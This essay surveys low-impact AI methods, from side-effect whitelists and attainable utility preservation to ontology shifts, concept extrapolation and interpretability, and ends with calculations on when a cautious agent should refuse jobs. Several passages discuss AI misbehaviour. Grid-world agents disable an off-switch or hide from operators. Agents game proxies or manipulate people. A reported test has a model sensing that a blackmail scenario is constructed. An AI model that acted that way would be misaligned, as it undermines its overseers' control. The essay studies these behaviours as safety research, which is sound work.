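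The difficulty is partly philosophical. In the original post, Turner listed ways of causing a forest fire, from lighting it, to persuading somebody else to light it, to setting off an unpredictable chain of events that ends in one. People usually feel less responsible for fires caused in the ways later in the list. Turner suspected this is because they can't foresee such results, an excuse that an agent with perfect foresight wouldn't have.

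### Curing the patient and then undoing it

Offsetting means cancelling the consequences of a success to keep total impact low. For example, an agent penalized for raw distance from the default outcome may rescue a vase, collect the reward, and then break the vase to bring about that outcome. A whitelist with a direction gives no credit for breaking the vase, and Turner at first believed that whitelisting avoided offsetting.

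Demski and another reader were not convinced, because the later consequences of success may not be on the list. Suppose "sick to healthy" is listed, and the agent cures someone who would otherwise have died. If she lives another 30 years and breaks two glasses a year, the 60 breakages beyond the baseline add a penalty of 540 points. Killing her after the cure would add 9 points if death had the same weight as a broken vase. A designer would give death a far larger penalty, but the agent could also keep her in suspended animation, which would add no penalty if it still classed her as a healthy person.

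Turner agreed that an agent of this kind would probably cure people and put them in stasis, but he attributed the problem to clinginess. An agent that isn't responsible for what the patient does later has no reason to stop her. This answer seems right, but it requires the designer to excuse the agent for other people's actions, and so to accept the risk that it will manipulate them.

### Effects that arrive late or change no object's class

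Demski observed that if the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent isn't penalized if every vase falls over just after it finishes. But if the penalty covers the distant future, the agent may try to keep everything from changing.

Another reader applied this to the step-by-step comparison. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will drop it a few steps later. By the time the vase breaks, it is already on the belt in both simulations, so it breaks in both and the agent incurs no penalty for the breakage. The designer could leave the change from "vase beside belt" to "vase on belt" off the list of permitted changes. But in a vase factory, the belt may carry the vase to the next stage of production, and putting it there is the agent's job. The list would therefore have to account in detail for what each belt does.

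Turner admitted that his description had allowed this and explained that he had intended the agent to run both simulations to the end at every step. When it is about to put the vase down, one simulation ends with a broken vase and the other doesn't, so it incurs the penalty then, and only once. This solves the problem if the agent can predict where the belt goes. A less capable agent might put the vase on the belt, look away, and later take the shards for a new, unrelated object.

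Some damage doesn't change any object's class. In Turner's example, an agent destroys everything stored on a hard drive by passing a powerful magnet over it, but the drive is still a hard drive. The kitchen robot that erased a phone number would also avoid a penalty, because the blackboard is still a blackboard. The designer could add a class for blackboards with writing on them, but the robot could then replace the number with a wrong one. Turner had no solution and wasn't sure that the version based on distances could represent such losses either.

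Location is a related gap. A reader pointed out that an agent might leave an object where nobody can retrieve it, and Turner replied that he hadn't thought of this. He was inclined to rely on the agent's ordinary goals to prevent this, reasoning that people with a badly misaligned AI would have more serious problems than lost objects.

Other effects are too thinly spread for the agent to notice. Turner thought the whitelist would catch pollution indirectly, because pollution eventually turns living trees into dead ones. But suppose one journey raises the probability of death by one in ten million for each of a million trees. The expected loss is a tenth of a tree, or one point on the scale above. No single tree's distribution changes measurably, so the correction for noise would probably remove the whole penalty. The reader who raised the conveyor belt example saw a worse possibility, that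 an agent would deliberately act through consequences too complicated to model. Turner agreed that modelling them was a lot to ask, and said he had wanted to see what a solution would look like with unlimited computing power.

### Demski's objection

Demski mainly objected that whitelisting isn't robust to greater capability. He expected it to help with house-cleaning robots but to stop helping at some level of capability between theirs and a superintelligence's. Impact can be measured in many ways, but an AI under strong optimisation pressure finds clever ways to score low on each measure while doing things nobody wanted. He thought the interesting problem was to define low impact so precisely that even a very intelligent system couldn't do this. He considered clinginess the worst of the known failures. Adding a safeguard to an AI that already has the right goals should at least do no harm,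 but this one would make such an AI try to reduce everybody's impact.

He also objected to Turner presenting the work as a contribution to short- and medium-term safety. He argued that a large literature on how to stop present-day systems from breaking vases might make people feel safe too early and draw money away from research on existential risk. He would not have minded a post that presented whitelisting as an interesting idea that doesn't work.

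Turner didn't dispute the technical point, and he had already said in his post that he was sceptical the method would scale. He answered that most research is incremental, and that clinginess hadn't been an obvious problem until he tried to build something. An engineer who at first thinks a whitelist only needs better software might follow the argument to where it fails and become interested in the harder problem. Demski later said he regretted his response because it was no way to treat a newcomer to the field.

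A third participant asked whether avoiding side effects could matter in the long run. Tasks like making money or winning a war inherently have many side effects. To do them well, an AI has to know which side effects people would accept, and an AI that knows this doesn't need a whitelist. Turner replied that the whitelist is a second line of defence, like an off-switch, for when the designers can't be sure the AI knows or cares what people would accept.

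Demski's judgement of the whitelist itself has held up better. None of the replies to clinginess works without perfect prediction, and even perfect prediction leaves the risk of manipulation. Turner moved on to a different measure three months later, but he designed its tests around clinginess and offsetting, which supports his case for publishing ideas that fail.

### A fixed rule or a price

Turner's method and Zhang and colleagues' method both allow an agent to make only approved changes, but they differ in how strictly they enforce this limit and in what the designer has to supply.

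| | Zhang and colleagues | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Permission covers | One feature, such as door 2 | A kind of change, such as dirty plate to clean plate |
| Changes without permission | Never | At a price |
| The designer supplies | A complete model of features and actions | Classes of objects and recordings of acceptable changes |
| If every route breaks the rules | The agent asks, or reports that it can't do the task | The agent takes the best route after penalties |

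Turner's agent will break the vase if doing so yields more reward, after subtracting the penalty, than any alternative. If the penalty is 9 points per vase, it will break as many as two to complete a task worth 20 points, provided it has no better option. He regarded this as an advantage because the agent can still act when no perfect option exists, and it is one if the designer has set sensible penalties. Zhang and colleagues' agent doesn't need penalties, because its rule allows no exceptions.

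Turner doubted that anyone could write down the features of a real house. For example, if a robot may open an inside door, someone has to decide whether a door that is unlocked but closed, or one that is slightly ajar, counts as open. His own method only requires the agent to recognise doors. But the difficulty then lies in choosing the classes, because an agent whose only class is "door" won't distinguish an open door from a closed one.

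Turner also claimed that his method copes with chance and doesn't need a complete model. The first claim is a fair point against the strict rule, though Zhang and colleagues had suggested relaxing that rule where accidents are possible. The second is true only of the simplest version of his method. Turner conceded that an agent using an inaction baseline needs a model good enough to predict what would have happened if it had done nothing.

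### From objects to abilities

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) no longer tried to specify which changes are acceptable. They mentioned Zhang and colleagues' whitelist, but didn't want to assume that a designer can specify every relevant constraint. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action by how much it changes what the agent could achieve. Breaking a vase, for example, hinders every goal that involves vases. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many different goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if it doesn't know which one that is.

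The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could still expect to collect for goal *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = sum over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent divides this by the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) so that the units don't matter, multiplies it by a weight *λ*, and subtracts the result from its reward.

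For example, suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals and could collect 10 points for each if it did nothing now. Breaking a vase lowers one of these to 4. The penalty is 6, and with *λ* = 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 6/30, or about 0.13. Stealing a master key raises all three to 15, and the agent loses about 0.34. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because of cases like shutdown. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off could achieve far more by hiding from them, and if only losses counted, it could hide without penalty.

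Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. The agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner it can't be pulled out of, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a worker. The results depended heavily on the baseline.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
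| Attainable utility, step-by-step baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, with the baseline of never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Same, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Same, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Ordinary agent | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The second agent offsets its own effect on the vase. The vase would have fallen off the belt if the agent had never acted, so the agent is penalized at every later step in which the vase is intact. It therefore puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. The third agent is clingy. It is penalized for any departure from the starting state, so it stops the pallet.

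Delayed effects caused trouble here too. In the off-switch world, the agent has two steps to disable the switch. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting barely reduces what it could achieve. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, a goal of staying switched on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits. The difference of 1 is far too small to deter it from disabling the switch. The successful agent instead simulates doing nothing for several steps, by which time the operators have shut it down and the difference is large. This simulation requires a model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error without a model passed the other four tests but failed this one.

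The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five prevented side effects in the crate world. This is good evidence that in small worlds the ability to achieve one goal goes along with the ability to achieve others. A penalty weight above 1 made the agent so cautious that it never reached its goal. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed such penalties in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They judged the first results promising for some kinds of side effect but found that important problems remained.

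In October 2019 Turner rejected the assumption behind his whitelist, that impact is mainly a matter of how much the world changes. Rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would be an enormous physical change, but no one would have reason to care. Being locked in a room matters a great deal to the person inside, even though every object in the room stays what it was. Turner now thought that an event has an impact on somebody when it changes their ability to get what they want. He regretted helping to make vases the standard example, because they draw attention to objects. He has since also disowned the post's treatment of a reward function as a statement of an agent's goal. In his later view, reward is a signal that shapes an AI during training, and the resulting AI need not want reward at all. If so, subtracting a penalty from the reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will care about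 avoiding the penalty.

Later designs have taken up the penalty on abilities. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five goals in strict order of weight, which are to defer to a human, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, have little impact, and do its task. The fourth extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. With *k* auxiliary measures *u*ᵢ, the penalty is

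(1/*k*) × sum over *i* of |expected *u*ᵢ before the action − expected *u*ᵢ after it|

and it outweighs any possible gain on the task. If task rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact the agent can register is 0.1, the fourth goal needs more than 20 times the weight of the fifth. There is no list of permitted effects. Since expectations can shift when the agent merely learns something, the penalty may discourage learning, as Demski feared the whitelist would. Nayebi proves that an agent which maximises the weighted total in a one-step game always waits for human approval, and that in longer games the probability of a violation stays small if the agent has learned all five goals accurately enough. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjust the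 weight of the penalty as the agent works to keep bad outcomes below a chosen rate.

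## What happens when the AI's concepts change

Narrow concepts and whitelists both depend on a fixed vocabulary. Turner's whitelist needs classes such as "vase" and "shards", Zhang and colleagues' robot needs features such as "door 2", and a box around five good burritos needs measurements such as grams of salt. A system's ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories it uses to describe the world, and a change in that set is an ontology shift. After a shift, an old list may no longer have a clear meaning.

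*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its goal refers to things that its new model may not contain.

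An exact definition doesn't prevent this. LessWrong's *ontology identification* describes an AI that has to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives two reasons why this definition could still fail. People may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, since protons are made of quarks, and quarks may be made of something smaller. Even if people know exactly what diamond is, they may not know how to find it in the AI's model of the world.

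Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever the AI believes. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy that an agent might manipulate, as with the printed picture of a sandwich. Designers could also prevent the AI from revising its ontology, but then it couldn't learn much.

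### One floor or 400 tiles

Turner's example of an ontology shift is a tiled floor. Suppose the whitelist permits "dirty floor to clean floor" but not "floor to broken floor", and the robot loses 10 points for each complete change of class that isn't on the list. It can mop without penalty, but it loses 10 points if it breaks up the floor.

Later the robot comes to see the floor as 400 separate tiles, each either dirty or clean. If it prises them all up and stacks them by the door, it is not penalised, because every tile is still a tile. Turner pointed out this failure. The same shift also causes the opposite failure, in which mopping the floor involves 400 forbidden changes because "dirty tile to clean tile" was never on the whitelist.

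| | Penalty when the robot sees one floor | Penalty when the robot sees 400 tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mopping | 0 | 4,000 |
| Prising up the tiles and stacking them | 10 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues' robot, by contrast, would treat all the new features as locked. It might start with permission to change whether the floor is clean and an order not to change whether it is intact. After the shift it has 800 features, two for each tile, and no instructions about any of them, so it can neither mop nor remove a tile. This is the safer error, but only if the new description has a feature for whether each tile is in place. If the description records only dirt, the robot can take up the floor without changing a locked feature.

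Relearning the whitelist from the original examples fixes only part of the problem. Turner's agent learns its whitelist from recordings, and a recording of somebody mopping shows 400 dirty tiles becoming clean. If the robot reprocesses that recording using the new description, mopping is no longer penalized. Removing tiles also remains unpenalized, because a whitelist can't forbid a change that the description doesn't record.

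Narrow concepts can be repaired in the same way, but a finer description has more features, so the smallest box around the examples needs more examples to be useful. The same guarantee takes 351 examples with two features and about 332,000 with 800.

### Matching the predictions of two models

De Blanc proposed translating the old goal into the new ontology automatically. His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. The agent takes an action, the model moves to another state with some probability, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. The old and new models share the same actions and possible observations.

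The translation φ assigns each new state a set of probabilities over the old states. A second translation, φ⁻¹, goes the other way, though it needn't be an exact inverse. To judge a pair of translations, the agent starts in a new state, translates it into old terms, predicts the result of an action with the old model, and translates the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The agent also makes the same comparison in the other direction, and checks that both models predict similar observations. It looks for the pair that minimises

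sum over *x* of [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

Here *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ are the old and new models' predictions of how action *x* changes the state, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ are their predictions of what the agent will observe. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all states.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can tell the two ends apart, but the positions between them look alike. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of 10 runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The translated goal was therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

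This would help with the floor if the robot's old model predicts that a trolley rolls over an intact floor and gets stuck on a broken one. When all the tiles are in place, the trolley rolls, so the new state corresponds to "intact". When the tiles are stacked by the door, the trolley gets stuck on the rough surface beneath, so the new state corresponds to "broken", and the robot loses its 10 points again. If one tile is missing and the trolley gets stuck on one push in 100, the translation might be 99% "intact" and 1% "broken". The robot then loses a tenth of a point for removing that tile, a penalty that Turner's correction for sensor noise might cancel.

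A worse problem is that φ has to map every new state to an old one. Some old floor tiles contain asbestos. A robot that learns about asbestos can represent a room with an intact floor and dangerous dust in the air, but its old model has no such state. The closest match is probably "intact floor", so the robot incurs no penalty for releasing the dust. The translation preserves old prohibitions but adds none for dangers that the old model couldn't represent.

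De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. Even if each of the 400 tiles is only present or absent, the new model has 2⁴⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹²⁰.

### Requiring the same score for the same world

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky argued that learning what something consists of should not, by default, change how much anyone values it. For example, people who value warmth for its own sake might discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth was an illusion and that nothing has the value they cared about, which Yudkowsky compared to denying that somebody is wearing socks because there are only threads. Or they could transfer the value to the moving particles, since that is what heat always was.

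Yudkowsky presented this as a recommendation because logic doesn't require it. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that cares about moving particles. He appealed to people who are still unsure and would presumably rather not end up valuing nothing.

TurnTrout had independently reached a similar idea, "utility normalcy", which requires an agent to give the same world the same score before and after it changes its ontology. The tile-floor agent fails this test. Its penalty for a mopped room rises from 0 to 4,000 points, while its penalty for a room with the floor torn up falls from 10 to 0.

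The test detects a bad translation but doesn't produce a good one. To apply it, someone has to know which old and new states describe the same worlds. Turner added that even with the right mapping, it seems hard to prove that a whitelist will keep its meaning.

Sometimes one old concept splits into several new ones. If people had valued "heat" in both fireplaces and chilli peppers, they would have to decide whether both still counted once they learned that these were different things. The robot may likewise find that "floor" covers both tiles set in cement, which it would be damaging to break up, and loose slabs that people routinely lift to reach the pipes. The old scores don't settle how to treat the slabs, because nobody had the difference in mind.

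Other concepts rest on a mistake. People once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and some of them might have come to value the fluid itself. Yudkowsky thought it would be silly for them to look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, instead of going back to what they liked about warmth and starting again from there. Similarly, a household might let its robot rinse raw chicken because it believes that rinsing removes bacteria. Once the robot has a better model of bacteria, it could keep the permission, or it could go back to the household's reason and stop rinsing. Stopping is better for the household, but it requires the robot to decide which permissions rest on errors, and a whitelist was supposed to leave such decisions to people.

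### Locking what doesn't translate

An agent could also treat everything it can't translate as forbidden, and ask about it. Turner suggested a version of this for ordinary gaps in the list. If one unlisted change blocks many otherwise good plans, the agent can propose adding it. The agent should be indifferent to whether the person says yes or no, so that it has no incentive to manipulate them.

Before mopping a tile floor, a robot that asks about features one at a time might need 400 answers, but a robot that asks about kinds of change needs only one, for "dirty tile to clean tile". The question also has to be in words the user understands. A user can easily say whether the robot may mop the floor, but might not know whether it may alter the surface energy of glazed ceramic.

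Removing tiles is harder to handle. The robot asks about changes it notices, and under a description that records only dirt, it notices none. The rule therefore needs an alarm for changes in the ontology itself, so that a person can check what the new one omits. Out-of-distribution detectors work poorly for this, because the room may look exactly as it did the day before.

### Extending a concept in several directions

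Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has worked on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that a model "splinters" when the features behind a goal stop working as they used to. He sees this as a matter of degree. A car in a new colour is still obviously a car, but a change in fundamental physics may leave it unclear what to do.

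Armstrong's toy formalism consists of features, a probability distribution over their values, and translations from one set of features to another. A model of a gas might start with pressure, temperature and volume, linked by the ideal gas law. A better model has atoms bouncing around. The agent translates the second model into the terms of the first and compares their predictions. If there is only one type of atom, the old law can reappear as a statistical summary, and the new model is purely a refinement. If there are several types, the predictions may differ, in which case the agent has also found errors in its old model. Armstrong said the formalism can express any ontology shift, including hopeless ones, and he wasn't sure it was useful except as an aid to thinking.

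Armstrong's practical work began with pictures. In one set, smiling people had the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people had "sad". An AI rewarded for "happy" pictures has no reason to distinguish the face from the word until it can change the text. It can then produce gloomy faces with "happy" written on them. Armstrong's team published a benchmark in which the AI has to detect that the two features no longer match and produce several possible interpretations of its reward.

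A simpler set of pictures had one handwritten digit above another, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a computer could classify the pictures by the upper left curve of the top digit, or by any of hundreds of other details. Armstrong found that unlabelled pictures can help the AI choose between these features. If it sees many pictures with a zero above a one, it learns that the two digits can vary separately and are the features worth distinguishing.

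For the tile floor, the AI might produce three candidates for what "intact floor" meant: that all the tiles are in the room, that every tile is in its place, or that people can walk across. Mopping keeps the floor intact under all three. Stacking the tiles by the door keeps it intact under some but not others, so the robot asks. Unlabelled data would help too, because a robot that has seen boxes of tiles in a shop knows that tiles can exist without being part of a floor. Of the four rules, this one deals best with Turner's example, but it works for the same reason as the learners that wait for every hypothesis to agree, and it has the same weakness, which is that at least one candidate has to depend on whether the tiles are in place.

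Asking isn't always possible, and Armstrong suggested that the agent could also combine the candidates cautiously, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores. Say one candidate rewards spotless tiles and another rewards tiles that are in place. Lifting the tiles and scrubbing them in the sink scores 30 on the first and 1 on the second, while mopping scores 15 and 10. Lifting wins by 31 to 25 if the scores are simply added, but mopping wins by 5.0 to 3.4 if their natural logarithms are added, because a very low score on either candidate greatly reduces the total.

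Filan objected that there are always new features along which a concept might change. The Bitcoin blockchain, for example, grows longer almost every day. "I want a high bank balance" could be extended to mean that the person always wants one, or that the person wants one until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Once it reaches that length, the two extensions call for opposite things, and no combination satisfies both.

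Armstrong replied that an agent should ignore sudden reversals unless something in the person's behaviour points to one. He agreed that his method of combining candidates, which he called a placeholder, doesn't work when they are direct opposites. His reply is sensible, but it means the agent needs a preference for simple extensions, and someone has to decide how strong that preference should be. Cohen and Hutter's planner allows for some hypotheses of this kind, and this caution makes it call its mentor more often.

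Armstrong also has a hopeful conjecture about cases like the smiling faces, though he said he hadn't proved it. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the goal "make videos of happy people" fits the data best. But he strongly believes that for an AI with a good model of the world, "make actual people happy" ranks not far behind, and well ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, a person might only need to rule out a few bad candidates.

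### Concepts that another model must contain

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues mathematically that some concepts survive a change of ontology. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain them differently. Alice and Bob could be the same AI before and after such a change.

A latent is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a die. Alice and Bob agree on two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which might be two batches of 500 rolls. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂:

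P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

The second, redundancy, is that either set alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

The die's bias approximately meets both. Each batch gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, and once the bias is known, the rolls in one batch provide no information about the rolls in the other. The temperature of a gas is another example, because a thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the container, and distant parts of the gas are almost independent once the temperature is known.

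The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ and that both use latents that satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever Bob's latent is, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short. If Alice can work out her latent from either set of observations, then it is information that the two sets share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Alice's. Conversely, Bob could choose either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so she must be able to work out her latent from either set alone, which is redundancy.

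The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and ask whether heads or tails is more common in a batch of 1,000 flips. Seeing a second batch from the same coin leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer for the first, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

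Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell cite both as evidence that minds converge on similar concepts. But natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires two sets of observations to share something that each set fully reveals, and to be otherwise independent.

The theorem assumes that the old and new models make the same predictions, but an AI usually changes its ontology because the old one predicted something wrongly. The robot may have begun to think in tiles because a single tile came loose, which its old model of the floor didn't allow for. The theorem covers only the observations for which the two models' predictions still match.

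"Vase" probably comes close enough to be useful. Either of two photographs taken from opposite sides of a vase is usually enough to recognise it, so the concept is roughly redundant. Mediation fails because the photographs also share a colour and a size, which the word "vase" doesn't specify. But the argument that Bob's latent must contain Alice's requires hers only to be redundant. So if a later model explains everything the photographs have in common, it contains enough information to determine whether the object is a vase.

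Whether the vase is intact is less secure, and this is what the whitelist has to protect. A crack at the back appears in only one photograph. The floor has the same problem. A look at one corner shows that the floor is tiled, but not that a tile is missing from another corner. Two complete inspections a minute apart would both show the missing tile, so how secure these facts are depends on which observations the agents compare.

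Small errors also add up quickly. If each photograph leaves a 5% doubt about whether the object is a vase, that is about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The theorem then allows the later model twice that, or a 14% doubt. These figures are averages, but a search for edge cases would concentrate on the objects where the translation is wrong.

"Harm" looks like a much worse candidate. A broken leg shows up in an X-ray and in how a person walks, so "broken leg" might well be redundant. But an erased phone number, a lost job and a broken leg have no common trace from which an observer could infer "harm". Harm also depends on what people want. A surgeon and an attacker may make similar cuts, and two agents could agree about every physical consequence but disagree about which cut was harmful. This suggests a list of specific injuries and losses would survive a shift better than a single entry for harm,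 though it would bring back the problem of thinking of them all.

### Reading the concepts in a network

Even when a theorem guarantees that the new model contains the concept "vase", people who want to apply a whitelist written in human terms to a neural network still have to find the matching concepts among its internal signals, and find them again whenever training changes them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what those signals represent and how the network uses them.

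Researchers gave up their hope that each neuron would stand for one concept and in 2023 began mapping combinations of neurons, called features, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (September 2026). A small network seemed to have a feature for God, but such features also responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection. Different teams also produced different maps of the same network. A whitelist that used a feature like this for "vase" would have no stable meaning even before the AI's concepts changed.

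In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that most single neurons do have one main meaning. One neuron in an image network had become a standard example of a neuron with mixed meanings because it responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata looked again and decided that it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. His preliminary estimate for the more recent Qwen3-32B was about 90%, according to thezvi's review of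 the work, *I Can See Everything*. Thezvi considers the work a real advance but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures don't measure the same thing.

Even if Cammarata is right, the V-shape neuron still illustrates a difficulty for whitelists. People can now understand what it detects, but nobody would put "V shape" on a list of permitted changes, and the neuron doesn't distinguish a cat from a car. Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete understanding. A neuron for pointed objects might do something different in combination with another neuron.

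Other tools translate internal activity into words without explaining the mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in English and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Both copies were rewarded according to how accurate the reconstruction was. The training did not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or understandable to people, but tests showed that they became more informative as training went on.

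Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and it declined to blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test, but the translated activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

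This kind of translation could help a person notice that a robot has begun to represent a floor as loose tiles. It would be less useful for enforcing a whitelist, because enforcement requires a definite answer about whether each change is permitted. A fluent description may also leave out the detail that matters.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction much as Google DeepMind's did. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, but had moved over the past year towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that people will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because more of the reasoning happens internally. This makes it more urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect internal activity directly. Lindsey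 reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less about its concepts from what it writes.

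## The cost in missed good options

All of these safeguards rule out some options that would have turned out well. For example, a learner that offers only powers of 10 misses nearly all the whole numbers, and the stricter limits on harm that Bengio and colleagues tested reduced their agent's reward. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with the benefit of a success.

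Suppose an action gains *G* if it turns out well and loses *L* if it turns out badly, while doing nothing scores zero. If *p* is the probability that it turns out well, its expected score is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*)

With *L* = 99 and *G* = 1, the agent should act only if it is more than 99% sure. It should therefore turn down an option that would succeed 98 times in 100.

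Say the kitchen robot could do 1,000 optional jobs, such as descaling the kettle or reorganising a shelf. The numbers are invented.

| Jobs | Chance that each goes well | Expected score per job | Good jobs refused | Bad jobs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 98% | −1 | 294 | 6 |
| 200 | 95% | −4 | 190 | 10 |
| 100 | 80% | −19 | 80 | 20 |

The robot does the first 400 jobs, for an average total score of 360. It refuses the other 600, although 564 of those would have gone well. An owner who checked the refusals would find 94% of them unnecessary, but the robot is right to refuse, because its total score would be −2,640 if it did all 1,000 jobs.

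The result depends on the designer's estimate of *L*. If a bad job actually loses 9 points instead of 99, the threshold should be 90%, and the robot gives up 340 points by refusing the 500 jobs with a 95% or 98% chance of success.

The result also depends on whether the robot's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that jobs it rates at 99.9% go well 99.9% of the time. If they go well only 98% of the time, the 400 jobs score −400 instead of 360. The opposite error is less serious. If the 300 jobs rated at 98% would succeed 99.9% of the time, the robot misses 270 points by refusing them. The robot loses at most 1 point by wrongly refusing a job but can lose 99 by wrongly accepting one, so a designer who doubts its calibration has a reason to raise the threshold further and tolerate more refusals.

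A few errors can matter even if the robot is well calibrated on most jobs. Suppose it mistakenly gives a 99.9% rating to one in 20 of the 600 jobs it ought to refuse. A robot that searches for highly rated jobs will find those 30. They lose 5 points each on average, which cancels over 40% of the gain from the good jobs.

### When doing nothing does the harm

The calculation assumes that nothing bad happens if the robot does nothing. Suppose instead that a dinner guest has a severe allergic reaction, and there is an adrenaline injector in the drawer. The robot has no permission to inject anybody, and the owner isn't answering. If doing nothing loses *D* on average, the robot should act when

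*p* > (*L* − *D*)/(*L* + *G*)

With the same *L* and *G* as before and *D* = 60, the threshold falls from 99% to 39%. If waiting is as bad as the worst result of acting, the robot should act on any chance of success, but a robot that treats silence as a refusal will do nothing while the guest gets worse.

A side-effect penalty with an inaction baseline does not penalize the robot for the guest's death, because the guest would have died without the robot too. Turner's original penalty, which counts every unlisted change, gives the robot a reason to help, so clinginess is useful here. TurnTrout discussed a similar case, in which sick people die if the agent does nothing, and presumed that curing them would be on the list or that the agent could ask to add it. A household that wrote its list with washing-up in mind may not have listed saving a guest or given the robot a way to ask.

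Stopping partway can also be dangerous. A robot that puts a pan of oil on a lit burner and then waits for permission to touch the dial may start a fire. Designers therefore need to choose a safe fallback for each stage of a task, which may be an action rather than a pause.

### Commands, tools and data flows

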